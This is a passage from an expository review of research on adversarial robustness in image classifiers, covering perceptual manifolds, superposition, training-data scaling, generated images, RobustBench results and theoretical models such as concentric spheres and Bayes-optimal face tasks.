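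Photographs raise a similar problem at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19, whereas random noise of the same length was imperceptible. Any ℓ2 budget that allows the noise therefore also allows the pineapple. A perfect measure of distance would place every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. But with such a measure, anyone could classify pictures perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing the measure is as hard as the original classification task.

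Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images can reliably mislead people. That is about three times the usual budget of 8/255, and the evidence has little bearing on the changes of length 0.5 in the relabelling experiment. The altered pictures in that experiment still looked like their original class, so by human standards a network that assigned them to the target class was wrong.

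### Could the input have come from the target class?

In the artificial models we know the distribution exactly, so we can calculate how likely an altered input is under each class. In the worked Gaussian example, a typical unaltered input is about 10³⁴⁷ times more likely under its own class than under the other. After an attack with ε = 0.5 on the one-example classifier, it is still about 10³²⁰ times more likely. Someone who knew θ would therefore have no doubt about the true class, even though a new classifier trained on such inputs with random relabelling can be accurate.

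In Prach and Lampert's hypercube, an attacked input combines coordinates that never occur together in either class, but a learner cannot detect this without a training example from the same corner. Too little data can therefore make an adversarial input look like an example of the target class even though it isn't one.

### How much does a network accept as a cat?

We cannot repeat these calculations for photographs because nobody knows their distribution. Salvatore and colleagues instead ask how large a set of inputs a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample it by starting from random noise, changing the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class, and stopping when it passes 90%.

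They then estimate the dimension of the set, roughly the number of independent ways in which its members vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along directions in which they vary independently, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 10. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and these distances become more similar as the dimension rises. This measure underestimates high dimensions when the number of samples is limited.

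| Set of images | Numbers per image | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images an ordinary network assigns to the class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images the most robust networks assign to it | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
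| Images an ordinary network assigns to it (80% confidence) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call this difference "exponential misalignment". They also found it in CLIP, a network that matches pictures to descriptions. The images that CLIP matched most strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000. Replacing the description with a string of random letters gave about the same result.

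Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension. Most samples looked like noise even for robust networks, and the exceptions came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, Salvatore and colleagues could recognize a horse, a dog and a deer, whose classes had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80, measured by participation ratio.

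They propose that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills almost all of image space must lie close to every picture. To support this, they calculate the distance from a random point to a randomly placed ellipsoid. With D coordinates in total, an ellipsoid of dimension d and a typical radius of R, the average squared distance is about

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

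In their simulation with 3,072 coordinates, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of low dimension to about 50 for one of full dimension. Even the latter is a distance of about 7, four times the Euclidean length of a change of 8/255 in every coordinate. In the formula, the ellipsoid's size matters as much as its dimension. If R is close to zero, the squared distance is D/6, or 512, whatever the ellipsoid's dimension.

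The Gaussian model gives another reason to doubt that dimension is the cause. The one-example classifier and the classifier that uses θ itself both have flat boundaries, and each assigns every point far enough to one side of its boundary to class +1. These two sets of points have the same dimension, but at ε = 0.5 only the classifier that uses θ is robust. The classifiers differ in the direction of their boundaries, which does not affect the dimension of the sets.

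Part of the correlation with robust accuracy also comes from the sampling method. Random noise varies independently in every pixel, so it has a very high participation ratio. If a network is fragile, a slight change to the noise is enough to make it confident, and the samples remain almost pure noise. For the networks with the highest dimensions, the squared distance between the starting noise and the final sample was close to zero. For a robust network, the method has to change the noise more, which gives the samples more in common. The participation ratio is therefore partly another measure of robustness, and its correlation with robust accuracy is weaker evidence of a cause than it appears.

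The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues measured only the photographs in a collection, while people can recognize cats in drawings and in photographs with faint speckles on every pixel. However, an ordinary network labels pure noise a cat with 90% confidence, which no person would do. A network's confidence that an altered picture is a dog is therefore almost no evidence that the picture could have come from the class of dogs.

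Salvatore and colleagues also argue that non-robust features cannot be the whole explanation, because robust networks shrink the entire set of inputs they confidently assign to a class rather than just ignoring particular patterns. This argument is not decisive, because a network that ignored faint patterns would need larger changes to an input before it became confident, so its set would also shrink under this sampling method.

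### Features that share directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism by which an input can score highly for a class it does not resemble. A layer of a network represents each feature it detects as a direction in the space of its internal values. With 20 internal values, only 20 directions can be at right angles to one another, but the layer can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Each active feature then also slightly activates the ones it overlaps with. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once.

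An adversary can activate many features at once. Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the feature for "dog", and the adversary can change their internal values by a total length of 0.5. Putting the whole change into one feature raises "dog" by 0.05. If we treat the features as independent, spreading the change evenly over all 100 changes each by only 0.05 but raises "dog" by 0.5.

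Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 input values into 20 and then restore them. By making the input values zero more often, they increased superposition, so the networks stored more features per internal dimension. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the number they stored. The inputs had no class labels and no faint patterns that predicted a label, so superposition can make a network fragile even without non-robust features.

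The evidence from real networks is less direct. An attack on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as estimated by an auxiliary network that breaks internal values down into features. The same technique reconstructed the internal values of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that their features overlap less. But they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

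Their account conflicts with that of Ilyas and colleagues only over what a perturbation contains. Suppose the feature for "dog" overlaps with the features for wheels and grass in one network. An attack could then increase the "dog" feature's activation by adding faint traces of wheels and grass. A new network trained on the altered images would learn something true about dogs only if its features overlapped in a similar way. If the attack added faint fur texture instead, the new network could learn about dogs no matter how it stored its features.

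Gorton and Lewis explain the success of relabelling by saying attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This explanation requires either a pattern that really predicts the target class, which would be a non-robust feature, or overlaps between circuits that recur across networks. Overlaps found in only one network better fit Nakkiran's images, which don't transfer between networks.

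Both accounts can also be true of the same network. If photographs contain many weak but useful patterns, a network can benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions, and robust training would make it discard some of them, leaving more room for the rest. Neither account requires a shortage of data. The small networks of Gorton and Lewis were fragile because they had 20 internal values for 100 features, and more examples would not have changed that.

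## Does more training data make real classifiers robust?

If image classifiers are fragile because they train on too few images, training on more should make them more robust. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues tested this by training networks on only part of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of house-number photographs). With more SVHN examples, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did, as one would expect if robustness takes more examples. On MNIST, robust training needed far fewer examples once they added a step that turns every pixel black or white, as their Bernoulli model had predicted.

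The CIFAR-10 results were harder to interpret, because robust accuracy was low even with all 50,000 training pictures. The best published robust accuracy on test pictures at the time was 47%, about 50 points below the same network's robust accuracy on its training pictures. The network's standard accuracy on test pictures was about 87%, so it failed to generalize mainly when under attack. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Testing this required more pictures than CIFAR-10 contains.

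### What each doubling adds

Prach and Lampert ran a more controlled version of the subset experiment. Halving the training set usually also halves the length of training, so they doubled the number of passes through the data each time. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Longer training on the same pictures helped much less.

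The full CIFAR-10 training set gave 62% robust accuracy. If each doubling of the data kept adding 5 points, it would take 6.4 more doublings, or about 4.2 million pictures in total, to match the 94% standard accuracy of an ordinary network. But the gains are unlikely to stay that large. They shrank on MNIST, where robust accuracy was already high. At 5 points per doubling, a million additional pictures should raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 84%. The best comparable network that Prach and Lampert cite reached 78.1% with a million additional pictures from an image generator, and its developers had also filtered those pictures with a model trained on 940 million images.

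Prach and Lampert suggest a simple reason for the steady gain per doubling. Suppose a network's success on a test picture depends only on the few training pictures most similar to it. The chance that the n-th training picture added becomes one of these is proportional to 1/n. These chances add up to about the same total between 1,000 and 2,000 pictures as between 10,000 and 20,000, so each doubling helps about equally.

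They also found that, after long training, a network without convolutions was about as robust as a convolutional one. The knowledge about images built into convolutional networks therefore doesn't seem to help robustness much, at least in networks designed for certification, although Schmidt and colleagues had suggested building more knowledge about images into networks.

### Extra pictures, real and generated

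In 2019, Carmon et al. and Zhai et al. separately argued that unlabelled pictures could meet much of the need for extra data. One method is to have an ordinary network label the pictures, then train a new network adversarially on the enlarged set. The worked case of the Gaussian model shows why this can succeed. A classifier trained on one labelled example is fragile, but it classifies 99.996% of clean inputs correctly, so it will almost certainly label nine more inputs correctly. Averaging all ten then gives a robust accuracy of 99.6% at ε = 0.5.

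The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks progress on real pictures. It tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a score if a stronger attack turns up. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it gives 44.04% for a well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 and 59.53% for the network of Carmon and co-authors. The two differ in more than their data. But one large design, with about 267 million parameters, appears on RobustBench both with and without additional pictures:

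| Year | Additional training pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows come from the same paper, so the difference of almost 9 points is a fair estimate of what additional real pictures contributed. The fourth row comes from Gowal and co-authors, and the last from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023). Wang's team used half as many generated pictures as Gowal's and still gained more than 4 points, which they attribute to a newer generator that makes more realistic pictures.

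In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the same budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) achieved this using 300 million generated images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a self-attention network, though this result was not on the leaderboard. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, their robust accuracy was 86.06%, compared with 70.90% for the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues.

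Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of images among 100 classes instead of ten. The best entry on RobustBench reaches 42.66% at ℓ∞ 8/255, but Wu and colleagues reached 44.07%.

Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of generated pictures directly. They trained the same network for the same number of passes and varied only the share of generated pictures in its training data. They measured robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 with a single 40-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack:

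| Share of generated pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Even a small share of generated pictures makes a large difference. If one pass covers 50,000 pictures, as is usual for CIFAR-10, a network with a 10% share sees about 5 million generated pictures during training and each original about 900 times. Standard accuracy rose as much as robust accuracy, so the difference between them was about 20 points at both ends of the table. An ordinary network reaches about 95% standard accuracy with the original pictures alone, so adversarial training seems to need more pictures even to do well on clean ones.

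### Is a generated picture new data?

Wang, Pang and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, got their results using images from the same generator, which was trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. The generated images contain no new observations of cats or trucks, unlike the unlabelled photographs that researchers added in 2019.

In the Gaussian model, generated data would not help. A learner with one example could treat it as an estimate of θ, generate a million inputs around it, and average them. This would only recover the original estimate, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 would still be about 0.0025%. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also covers this procedure, because it applies to anything a learner does with the same sample.

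On CIFAR-10, however, generated pictures raised the robust accuracy of Wu and colleagues' network by almost 17 points. The original 50,000 photographs must therefore contain enough information for a robust accuracy of about 75% against known attacks. Adversarial training on the photographs alone uses that information poorly, since the best RobustBench network trained without any additional pictures reaches only 58.09%. By Bubeck and colleagues' definitions, this part of the shortfall comes from the learning algorithm, not from a lack of data. Image generators also have some knowledge of pictures built into their design, which may be the kind of help Schmidt and colleagues had in mind.

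Pan, Tang and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking RobustBench* that the gains may be partly an artefact. The generated training pictures can closely resemble the test pictures in their features, which could inflate the scores. This would not amount to cheating, because a generator that has never seen the test pictures can produce similar ones only if the test pictures resemble those it was trained on. But the networks might then be less robust on photographs from other sources.

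### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach can go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, using seven sets of pictures that ranged from crude to very realistic. With few exceptions, a network saw each picture only once. They then fitted a formula to the networks' losses on attacked test pictures. For perfectly realistic training pictures, the formula is

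loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second, but E remains. Less realistic pictures increase both B and E, so even an unlimited supply of them leads to a worse result. The formula also predicted the losses well for two sets of pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it.

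With realistic images, training is most efficient when the size of the network and the number of images increase at about the same rate. Earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. With the same amount of computation, a 79-million-parameter network reached 71.59% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, almost a percentage point more than the 2023 network in the first table, which has more than three times as many parameters.

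The formula predicts that robust accuracy at this budget will rise very slowly and level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best network. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, even with unlimited perfect training images. That is about a billion times as much computation, and it would take 25,000 high-end graphics processors 3,000 years.

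These predictions extend far beyond the experiments, in which no network exceeded 74%, and the equation has a lower limit on the loss built into its form. The constants also describe only one family of convolutional networks, trained in one way. Wu and colleagues have already done slightly better with a different design, so the estimate of 10³⁰ operations is best read as the computation needed if we continue with the methods of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues also conclude that progress will require better algorithms and architectures.

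### People and the same attacked pictures

To find out where the predicted ceiling comes from, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network had misclassified. On average, they gave the original label to about 64%. If they also recognized all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The language model GPT-4 labeled only 44.12% of the misclassified pictures correctly.

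Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of these four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had turned the picture into a fairly clear image of another class. The rest no longer showed anything recognizable. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and people's accuracy 96.46%.

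Changes of 8/255 can therefore alter what a small, blurry picture shows, and a reasonable answer then counts as an error under the original-label convention. But the attack did not cause all of the human mistakes. People misjudged about 950 of the 2,629 attacked pictures, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. This implies that they misjudged about 300 of the unaltered pictures if the 25% means percentage points, or about 400 if it means a relative drop.

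The two figures of about 90% may also match so closely partly by coincidence. The attack targeted a robust network, and such attacks affect people far more than attacks on ordinary networks do. An attack on a less robust network would have fooled people less often, and one designed to fool people might have fooled them more often. The 90.46% is therefore not a fixed limit for CIFAR-10 at this budget. It also depends on the judgement of only three people, all members of the research team.

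### More data without an adversary

All the robust networks so far had some protection built into their training or design. If the simplest version of the data-shortage explanation is right, enough data should make that protection unnecessary. In the worked Gaussian case, plain averaging becomes robust with about ten examples, even though the learner never sees an attack.

CLIP is a good test of this prediction for photographs. OpenAI trained it in the ordinary way on 400 million captioned pictures, 8,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 15 image collections by having it choose the best description for each picture. Its standard accuracy was 76.6% on ImageNet and 94.9% on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 0% on all 15 collections.

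This is strong evidence that ordinary training on more photographs does not make classifiers robust at anything like the rate in the Gaussian model. The additional data may still have helped CLIP withstand smaller changes better than a network trained on fewer pictures would.

Ordinary training on more data does seem to help against image changes that aren't tailored to a particular network's weaknesses. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They covered pictures with geometric patterns, changed the colours, added noise and blur, and replaced photographs with drawings. A network failed if it recognized the original picture but misclassified the changed one. The changes were often easy to see and had no size limit, so the results are not robust accuracies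 in the usual sense.

On average, networks trained on ten times as much data failed about 3 percentage points less often. The failure rate predicted by the fitted formula falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to about 23% at 22 billion. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because networks with more training data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in size was associated with a drop of about 13 points. The choice of images also mattered. DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a carefully selected set of images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, although some other networks were trained on about 155 times as much data.

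The two results are compatible, because a network can get better at handling noise, blur and unusual styles while an adversary who searches for its weaknesses still succeeds every time. In the worked Gaussian case, the classifier trained on one example likewise withstood random changes but not the worst change of the same size.

### Adversarial training on pictures from the web

Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained a network of the CLIP type against an adversary from the start, using about a billion pictures from the web. During training, the adversary changed each picture to make it match the wrong caption. They compared this network, ΔCLIP, with two versions of OpenAI's CLIP that had received a short course of adversarial training on ImageNet, called TeCoA and FARE. Stanford Cars is a collection of photographs of car models:

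| Network | Adversarial training | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust at ℓ∞ 4/255 | Stanford Cars, standard | Stanford Cars, robust at ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | None | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| FARE | ImageNet only | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet only | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| ΔCLIP | About a billion web pictures | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

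The networks adversarially trained only on ImageNet were fairly robust on ImageNet but not on pictures of cars. ΔCLIP was robust on both, probably because its adversarial training used a much wider variety of images. The comparison is not fully controlled, since ΔCLIP is also a larger network and was trained partly on computer-written captions. ΔCLIP was not robust on satellite photographs, where its standard accuracy was 37.8% and its robust accuracy was 5.0%.

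Still, the difference between 0% and 60.0% on ImageNet is far too large for network size or captions alone to explain. Web pictures made a network robust only when the training included attacks. Adversarial training often needs five to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips and used about 5.8 billion pictures, counting repeats.

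Networks that specialize in ImageNet do even better. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is also 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used web-scale adversarial training to raise the record for robust accuracy by 11.4 points, to 71.0%, with a standard accuracy of 83.9%. They trained mostly on shrunken pictures to reduce computation. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used generated pictures to reach 71.54% against AutoAttack on ImageNet. Earlier attempts to use generated pictures there had brought only small improvements.

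### When more data makes things worse

Two theoretical results seem to contradict this. Min and co-authors (2021) showed that the test loss of a linear classifier adversarially trained on Gaussian data can rise as the training set grows, or fall, rise and fall again. Chen and co-authors (2020) proved that more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers.

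The worked case shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner may give each coordinate a weight between −1 and 1 and wants the highest possible average score under attack. It should then give a coordinate full weight if the estimated class mean there is larger than ε in size, and no weight otherwise. At ε = 1.5, a learner with perfect estimates would ignore every coordinate, because all the true means are +1 or −1. With only a few examples, however, noise pushes many estimates past 1.5, more often in the right direction than in the wrong one. Those coordinates are enough to classify clean inputs well:

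| Training examples | Coordinates with any weight | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 7,700 | 99.97% |
| 100 | about 1,600 | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | about 8 | about 71% |
| 2,000 | usually none | 50% |

As more data improves its estimates, the adversarially trained learner stops using the coordinates, because the adversary can cancel every one of them. An ordinary learner improves with every example, so the gap between the two widens. But no robust classifier exists in the worked case at ε = 1.5, and the adversarially trained learner did well on clean inputs only because its estimates were poor. At ε = 0.5, the same learner would eventually give full weight to all coordinates, and more data would make it more robust.

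Photographs at the usual budgets resemble the second case more than the first. In experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Bartoldson and colleagues, networks trained on more good images had higher robust accuracy, and the most robust networks also had high standard accuracy.

### How much of the gap has data closed?

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, an ordinary network has a standard accuracy of about 95% and a robust accuracy of zero. Adversarial training without extra images closes about 58 points of that gap. Generated images, together with larger networks and longer training, have closed about 17 more, leaving about 20. The invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study make up about 7% of the test set, so perhaps a third of the remaining gap is not a failure of the network.

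The last few percentage points of robust accuracy have taken a lot of computation, and not all of them came from more data. When Wu, Song and colleagues trained their larger network for five times as many passes over the data, its robust accuracy rose from 72.17% to 74.97%.

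## Do networks stay vulnerable when training data are unlimited?

CLIP was still vulnerable after training on 400 million captioned pictures, but even that may have been too few. Experiments on photographs can't settle the question, because the supply is finite and nobody knows what the best classifier for them would be. Artificial tasks avoid both problems. A computer can draw new examples from a known distribution at every training step, so the network never sees the same one twice. Researchers can also work out the most accurate classifier for that distribution and check whether it is robust. If it is, and the network stays vulnerable however many examples it gets, the cause must lie in the network or in how it learns.

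### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions. One sphere has radius 1 and the other 1.3, so a classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 never makes a mistake.

Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. It trained on 50 million distinct points and made no errors on 20 million test points. They then attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, so the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With further training, the distance to errors levelled off near 0.18, even as the loss on new points fell below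 one billionth.

Much of this is due to concentration of measure. Even a classifier that misclassifies only one in ten million points on the inner sphere must have errors within about 0.23 of a typical point, wherever those errors are. The restriction to the sphere also matters, because the spheres are only 0.3 apart. An adversary who could leave them could make the two classes coincide by moving each point 0.15, and no classifier could withstand that.

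Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, which squares the output of each hidden unit and adds up the results. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation. The network classifies both spheres perfectly if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million fresh points, all 500 α's were in this range. When the training set was limited to one million points, more than 300 α's fell outside it, although this network also made no errors on 20 million random test points.

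Suppose half of the α's are 1.1 and half are 0.5, so that all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, which gives a sum of 0.8, safely below 1. The network misclassifies the point only if more than 83% of the squared length is in the first group, which practically never happens by chance. But an adversary can make it happen by moving the point 0.36 along the sphere. For this type of network, adversarial examples did come from too little data.

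Training does not necessarily preserve a good solution either. When Gilmer and colleagues initialized the simpler network to classify both spheres perfectly, further training reduced its average loss, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps.

Schmidt and colleagues replied in a footnote that the task has "only one degree of freedom". They conjectured that the difficulty comes from the type of network, not from a limit on what can be learned from the data. The data are certainly sufficient, since a learner that looks only at a point's distance from the center needs just one example from each sphere and can put the border halfway between them. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a less specialized method that also works. The method links all pairs of points that are less than a chosen distance apart. Random points on the inner sphere are nearly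 always about 1.41 apart, and those on the outer sphere about 1.84. A limit slightly above 1.41 therefore links the inner points to one another and leaves the outer ones isolated.

How much data is enough for the spheres therefore depends almost entirely on the learner. Two points are enough for the first method. The ellipsoid network needed between one million and 50 million, and 50 million were not enough for the standard network.

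### Artificial faces with a known best classifier

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) built tasks with pictures that look much more like photographs than the spheres do. They fitted a statistical model to each of two classes of real pictures, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and then generated new pictures from the models. They made 12 tasks with faces and three with pairs of handwritten digits. The pictures are slightly blurred but realistic. Networks trained on the artificial faces scored only about five percentage points lower on real faces than networks trained on real ones.

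Each model is a mixture of nearly flat Gaussians. Those used for faces vary mainly in ten directions, with only a little noise in the others. Because the models are known exactly, a computer can calculate which class is more likely to have produced a picture. The Bayes-optimal classifier picks that class, and it was right on all the test pictures.

Richardson and Weiss prove that the optimal rule's robustness depends on a kind of symmetry. Suppose the clouds of both classes have the same spread along their main directions and the same tiny noise in every other direction. As the noise shrinks, each cloud flattens onto a surface, and the optimal rule comes down to giving each picture the class of the nearest surface. A change of length r alters the distance to any surface by at most r, so it cannot change the answer if r is less than half the distance between surfaces of opposite classes, however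 many pixels the picture has.

Without the symmetry, the most accurate classifier can be fragile. Suppose that in some direction both classes are centred on zero, but class A has a standard deviation of 0.01 and class B has a standard deviation of 1. Values beyond 0.03 are very unusual for class A but ordinary for class B, so the best border lies at about 0.03. Nearly every member of class A is within a few hundredths of that border, and more data would not move it.

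Richardson and Weiss made symmetric and asymmetric versions of their tasks. For telling men from women, the changes that fooled the optimal classifier had an average ℓ2 length of 0.9 in the asymmetric version and 3.3 in the symmetric one. On these faces, a change below 1.5 is almost invisible and a change of about 3 is obvious.

They then trained several classifiers on the symmetric versions, where a robust classifier certainly exists. The table gives the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each one:

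| Task | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear support vector machine | Kernel support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional networks were 98% to 100% accurate on clean pictures, but they were more vulnerable than the optimal classifier in all 15 tasks. Richardson and Weiss tested Schmidt and colleagues' explanation by generating new pictures throughout training, which increased the total to one million. Robustness did not improve significantly, and wider and deeper networks did not help either.

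A support vector machine separates classes with the border that leaves the widest margin between them. The kernel version compares a new picture with stored training pictures and gives closer ones more weight. A small change to the picture has little effect on these distances, much as with the optimal rule. The kernel machine learned from the same data as the networks, so the data contained enough information for a far more robust classifier. However, its clean accuracy was lower on some tasks, ranging from 86% to 100%, and Richardson and Weiss had to choose how quickly the weight falls off with distance. If it falls off too slowly, the kernel machine behaves like the linear one.

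The linear classifier was the most fragile, yet it classified every clean test image correctly. The symmetric data must therefore contain a fragile pattern that predicts the label as well as the robust rule does. This pattern is what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful non-robust feature, although the best classifier does not need it.

In an even simpler task, each class consisted of a single face with random noise added, which is a version of the Gaussian model with small noise. The optimal border is flat and lies halfway between the two faces, but a convolutional network still learned a fragile classifier.

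It is harder to draw conclusions about real photographs from this. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, fooling the kernel machine again took larger changes than fooling the convolutional network, but the kernel machine's accuracy on unaltered images was about 7% lower on average. It may have gained some of this robustness by losing accuracy, whereas the optimal classifier on the symmetric data is both robust and accurate.

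### Few examples, but perhaps a hopeless search

Bubeck and colleagues prove more generally that robust learning can take few examples. Suppose at least one of N candidate classifiers is almost perfectly robust. We attack every candidate on every training example and keep the one that fails least often. A candidate with a robust error above 1% has less than a 0.99ⁿ chance of classifying all n attacked examples correctly, so n only has to grow with the logarithm of N to rule out all the bad candidates.

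In the worked case of the Gaussian model, each of the 10,000 entries of θ is +1 or −1, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. By this argument, about 690,000 examples are enough to reduce the robust error to 1%. Averaging needs only ten, but the argument doesn't rely on the data being Gaussian.

For more realistic data, Bubeck and colleagues assume that a neural network of limited size could generate each class, at least approximately. The number of examples that is enough is then roughly proportional to the generator's number of weights times its number of layers, with a logarithmic factor. For a generator with 50 million weights in 50 layers, the product alone is 2.5 billion, or 50,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Far fewer examples might be enough, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number needed.

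The same formula explains the exponential requirement in Prach and Lampert's hypercube theorem. The hypercube's 4.2 million corners can be labeled in any way, so there are 2 to the power of 4.2 million candidates. The logarithm of that number is in the millions, and it doubles with each additional coordinate. Bubeck and colleagues get a small number by assuming a much shorter list of possible tasks.

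The exponential lower bound of Diochnos and colleagues depends on the true-label convention. The method of Bubeck and colleagues requires a learner to measure a candidate's robust error on the training examples. A learner can do this under the original-label convention but not under the true-label convention, because the training data do not contain the true labels of altered inputs.

Even with enough examples, nobody could test all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Averaging avoids this search in the Gaussian model, but Bubeck and colleagues construct a task that probably has no such shortcut. Inputs from both classes look like the same round Gaussian cloud except in a few hidden directions. Along each of these, the two classes cluster around different, interleaved values. If x is an input's position along one of these directions, then for both classes the averages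 of x, x², x³ and so on, up to a high power, match those of an ordinary bell curve.

In principle, a number of examples proportional to the dimension is enough to identify the hidden directions, and someone who knows them can classify these inputs robustly. However, gradient descent and most other known learning methods work from averages over the data. Bubeck and colleagues prove that any such method needs exponentially many averages, even if each is exponentially precise. Averages that precise would require far more data than anyone will ever have, so collecting more data would not remove the obstacle. As in the hypercube, adding one coordinate that contains a faint copy of the label makes ordinary learning easy.

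This proves that the third explanation on their list, intractable computation, is possible. They say the most important open question is whether anything similar holds for natural data. Intractable computation could explain at most part of the vulnerability on CIFAR-10, since adversarial training already finds classifiers that withstand known attacks on about three quarters of the test pictures.

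### Why gradient descent can prefer the fragile solution

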